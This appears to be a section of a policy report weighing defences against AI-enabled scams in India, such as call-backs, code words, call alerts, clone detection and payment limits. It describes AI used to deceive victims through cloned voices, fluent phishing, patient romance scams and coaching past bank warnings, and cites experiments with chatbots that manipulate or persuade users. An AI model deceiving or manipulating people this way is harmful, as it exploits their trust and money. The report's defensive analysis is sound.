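Advice to look for spelling mistakes only helps if scams contain them, and AI can correct them all. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found AI-written emails less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails. The more personalised an AI email seemed, the less they suspected it.

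Teaching people to spot flaws in fake videos helps only a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, gave them feedback and showed them the same videos again. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%, and they still overestimated it by about 12 points.

Many criminals still write badly, so looking for mistakes will catch some scams for years. But someone who has learned that scams contain mistakes may trust a message because it has none. Firm rules, such as that nobody needs a PIN to receive money, are safer because they apply however fluent the caller is. A caller could invent an exception, such as a new government rule, so lessons should teach that anyone who claims an exception is lying.

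Roy and colleagues' reason for teaching people about manipulation tactics is that the tactics outlast any particular scam, which should still be true when software writes the messages. There is some evidence that people resist AI persuasion better when they expect it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued against their political views. A short notice saying that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may be selective with facts cut the change in participants' attitudes by about 48%. It did not clearly reduce their trust in AI generally.

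Political arguments are a poor substitute for scams, because the participants had nothing to fear and read the notice just before the conversation. AI can also avoid the tactics people have learned to spot. In the week-long experiment on romance scams, the AI won people's trust with short, friendly messages and no deadlines. Training people to spot tactics would do little against such a patient scammer, but the scammer still has to ask for money eventually, and that request can be the cue for a verification routine.

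### Calling back and family code words

If Meena hangs up and dials the number she has saved for her son, her call will go to his real phone, however good the voice clone is. This works even if the scammer made her son's number appear on her screen.

The main weakness of calling back is that people tend to do it when something feels wrong, and a good voice clone doesn't feel wrong. Meena therefore needs to call back whenever someone unexpectedly asks for money, even if she is sure it is her son. If 40% of people remembered to do this and 80% of those reached the right person, the routine would prevent up to 32% of losses. Those percentages are guesses, because no trial appears to have tested calling back against cloned voices. The Ugandan training taught a similar routine, but its results don't separate AI-made scams from others.

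The caller may say his phone is broken, or Meena's son may not pick up. She then needs a second number to ring, such as her daughter-in-law's or the hospital's.

A family can also agree on a secret code word that anyone who rings to ask for money must say. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose family adopted code words after scammers used AI voices to target older people they knew. This is an anecdote, and there seems to be no trial of whether families remember their word or insist on hearing it.

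In the Nigerian trial, a quarter of people answered a message that lacked the promised code, which is discouraging. A family code word may be easier to remember than a five-digit number, but a caller can claim to be too badly hurt to remember it, and a frightened son might really forget. Calling back is the better habit because it needs no shared secret, and the code word is most useful when nobody picks up that call.

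### Alerts during a call

Software can also warn users about a possible scam before they send any money. Systems such as the one in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) do this by using a language model to analyse the conversation as it happens.

In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played a simulated call from a fake prosecutor to 98 people in South Korea. One group got no alerts, one got a single warning when the caller asked about their finances, and one got running predictions of what the caller would say next. In the last part of the call, average suspicion scores were 4.4 without alerts, 5.6 with the single warning and 5.7 with the predictions.

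Kim and colleagues conclude that running predictions during a scam call work better than a single warning, which made no clear difference to suspicion over the whole call. But the warning came after most of the call had passed, and from then on it raised suspicion nearly as much as the predictions did, so one well-timed alert may be enough. The script came from real scams by human callers, and the researchers measured suspicion, not whether people would pay.

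*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) also supports well-timed warnings. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip or researched a presentation with chatbots that tried to steer their choices. Without help, people followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 54%, while a briefing beforehand made no clear difference. Most participants never reported a manipulative reply, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without teaching them to recognise manipulation.

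False alarms could still make scam-call detection impractical. Kim and colleagues' best model was 98% accurate and wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine calls. Two of their smaller models, which would be more practical on a cheap phone, wrongly flagged about 12%. If one call in 100 is a scam, the best model would raise about two false alarms for every scam it caught, and the two smaller models would raise about 12. All the genuine calls in the test were police summonses, so error rates on ordinary family calls could be very different.

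Alerts may also come too late for the scams that suit voice cloning best. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a call will develop. The system warned early about a fake customer-service agent who moved gradually from a free coupon to a small payment, but it missed a caller who immediately said the victim's son had been kidnapped and demanded a ransom. A call in a son's cloned voice would probably be just as abrupt. A simpler system could respond to any unexpected request for money, but it would also interrupt many legitimate ones.

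### Automatic detection of cloned voices

Software is much better than people at detecting fake audio, at least in tests. The automatic detector in Müller and Choong's listening game was right more than 93% of the time.

A voice-clone detector that is 93% accurate would still raise too many false alarms for everyday use. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, the detector would raise about 75 false alarms for every clone it caught. Detectors also have to keep up with new cloning software, and the Behavioural Insights Team notes that scammers adapt quickly once they know how a detection tool works.

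A detector that misses a cloned voice could make the scam more believable. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research in which people found unlabelled posts more believable when other posts carried warning labels. Similarly, if Meena's phone usually warns her about fake voices, the lack of a warning could convince her that the caller is her son.

The content of an alert matters too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" label. When the label also disclosed the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

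The plain label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Meena doesn't know this about the caller who sounds like her son, so she would learn something vital from the same label. She would learn much less from it on the gas company call, since genuine companies use automated voices too. In both cases, an alert with instructions to hang up and ring a number she trusts would be more useful, and a false alarm would then only mean making an extra phone call.

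### Limits, delays and account screening

Spending limits, delays and account screening rely on details of the payment, such as its amount and the history of the receiving account. Those details are the same whether a person or software persuades the victim. The controls have not been tested directly against AI-made scams, but there is a stronger case that they will keep working than there is for defences that rely on the victim's judgement.

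If AI makes small scams more common, a delay that starts at ₹10,000 will miss more of them. A low spending limit covers small payments too, and it could also deter scammers. With the collection costs in the earlier example, a scammer using software needs about ₹3,100 from each victim to break even, so a limit of ₹1,500 would make the scam unprofitable. The costs in that example are invented, and many real scams must be cheaper to run. To deter scammers, the limit would also have to be common, because they can't see who has one.

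Criminals might use AI to open more mule accounts, for instance by using a fake face to fool identity checks. That would make checks for earlier fraud reports less useful, but it wouldn't hide how mule accounts behave. Account screening should therefore keep much of its effect if banks act within minutes.

Payee-name checks are weaker. If the check shows the name Suresh Yadav, a scammer using a clone of her son's voice could tell Meena that Suresh Yadav is the hospital cashier, and she would have little reason to doubt it.

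Refund rules don't depend on how the scammer persuaded the victim. If banks have to refund victims, a rise in AI-made fraud also gives banks more reason to prevent it. But India's compensation for small losses, which a person can receive only once in their lifetime, would protect people less if AI caused them to be scammed more often.

### When scammers coach their victims

Human scammers already persuade victims to ignore warnings and wait out delays. Software can do this with thousands of people at once, so a one-hour delay no longer adds much to the scammer's costs. It could also prepare a different excuse for each bank's warning. Kim and colleagues point out that a scammer posing as a prosecutor can answer a scam alert with legal threats and forged court documents.

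A scammer's coaching is most dangerous when the victim can switch off the protection, so a day's wait before a payment limit rises or a new payee is whitelisted matters even more in those cases. Banks can also use a delay to check the receiving account, since coaching the victim doesn't change what the bank finds there.

Trusted-person approval has a different weakness. A scammer could clone Meena's voice, ring her son and ask him to approve the payment quickly. Suppose that before AI, scammers fooled 20% of customers, and 20% of their trusted people approved the payment without checking. Then 4% of customers lost money. If AI raises both rates to 30%, 9% will lose money. Approval would then prevent 70% of losses instead of 80%, but 9% is still far below the 20% who would have lost money before AI without it.

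The son can restore much of the protection by calling Meena on her own number before he approves anything. Banks would also have to stop scammers from persuading victims to nominate an accomplice as their trusted person. In April, the Reserve Bank of India asked how banks should verify a trusted person who isn't their customer. An accomplice could get in by this route.

When a scam lasts weeks, someone outside the conversation can still reach the victim. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a programme in Western Australia that, from 2013 to 2017, looked for suspicious transfers and wrote to the senders. Of those who got a letter, 73% stopped sending money and 13% sent less. Some would have stopped anyway, and a letter doesn't help someone who can't read it or who will lose everything in an afternoon. But a visit or call from the bank could also warn the victim, and a scammer's software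 can't easily prevent that.

### AI as a practice partner

AI can also give people cheap practice at recognising scams. Recorded training is already inexpensive. Bird and Mazer estimate that adapting the Ugandan game to another country costs $20,000 to $35,000, and the company that delivered it works in 66 languages. An AI playing the scammer could also respond to whatever the learner says and switch to a new scam without another recording session.

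*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared practising with an AI scammer to reading official anti-fraud articles among 846 Chinese undergraduates. The AI played ten types of scammer, by text or in a synthetic voice, and then explained which tricks it had used. Students who practised scored higher on an eight-question test of fraud awareness than those who read the articles. The test did not include a realistic scam, so the students may have gained mostly knowledge about fraud.

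Neither this trial nor the one with older adults in China included people who couldn't read, and neither checked whether practice made people reject genuine requests. For Meena, the most useful form of practice would probably be a free phone call in her own language that mixed genuine and fake requests and had her practise hanging up and calling back. Software that works well in Hindi may still handle a village dialect poorly, so developers would need to test it with its intended users.

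### Summary of the defences

The judgements in this table apply to a first-time user who pays through UPI. "Inference" means no trial appears to have tested the defence against AI-made scams.

| Defence | Evidence before AI | What AI removes | Direct test or inference | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips on surface cues | Caught more scams but rejected more genuine messages | Most of the cues | Partial test: AI emails seemed less suspicious | Weak and getting weaker |
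| Firm rules about PINs | Not tested alone | Very little | Inference | Worth teaching to everyone |
| Training on tactics | Better test scores in India | Clumsy or obvious pressure | Partial tests in Canada and China | Helps, but may not keep losses down |
| Calling back | Similar routine cut victims by about 20% in Uganda | The doubt that prompts a check | Inference, plus one quiz | Best personal habit, if every money request triggers it |
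| Family code word | None | Little, while the word stays secret | Inference | Useful backup |
| Payment warnings | Cut fraud on Alipay by 29% to 46% | The victim's doubts about the story | Partial test: labels cut money put into scams by 31% | Good if accurate and rare |
| Payee-name check | Effect unclear | Doubts about an unfamiliar name | Inference | Modest help for people who can read |
| Live call alerts | Raised suspicion in a simulated call | The slow build-up that gives software time | Partial test in AI chats, not scams | Promising but unproven |
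| Clone detection | Not applicable | Accuracy, as cloning improves | Tested on recordings, not scam calls | Backup only |
| Payment delay | No clear estimate | The scammer's cost of waiting | Inference | Useful for large payments, little help with small ones |
| Spending limit | No trial | Little, unless the victim raises it | Inference | Strong if raising it takes a day |
| Trusted-person approval | No trial | Some of the second person's independence | Inference | Strong, but India's draft leaves out UPI |
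| Account screening | No published error rates | Some identity checks on new accounts | Inference | Likely to hold up if banks act quickly |
| Call screening | Many calls blocked, but no trial | Little, if scammers still call in bulk | Inference | Helpful, but misses messaging apps |
| Refunds | British fraud fell by about 21%, partly because of the rule | Nothing | Inference | Covers losses however the scam was made |
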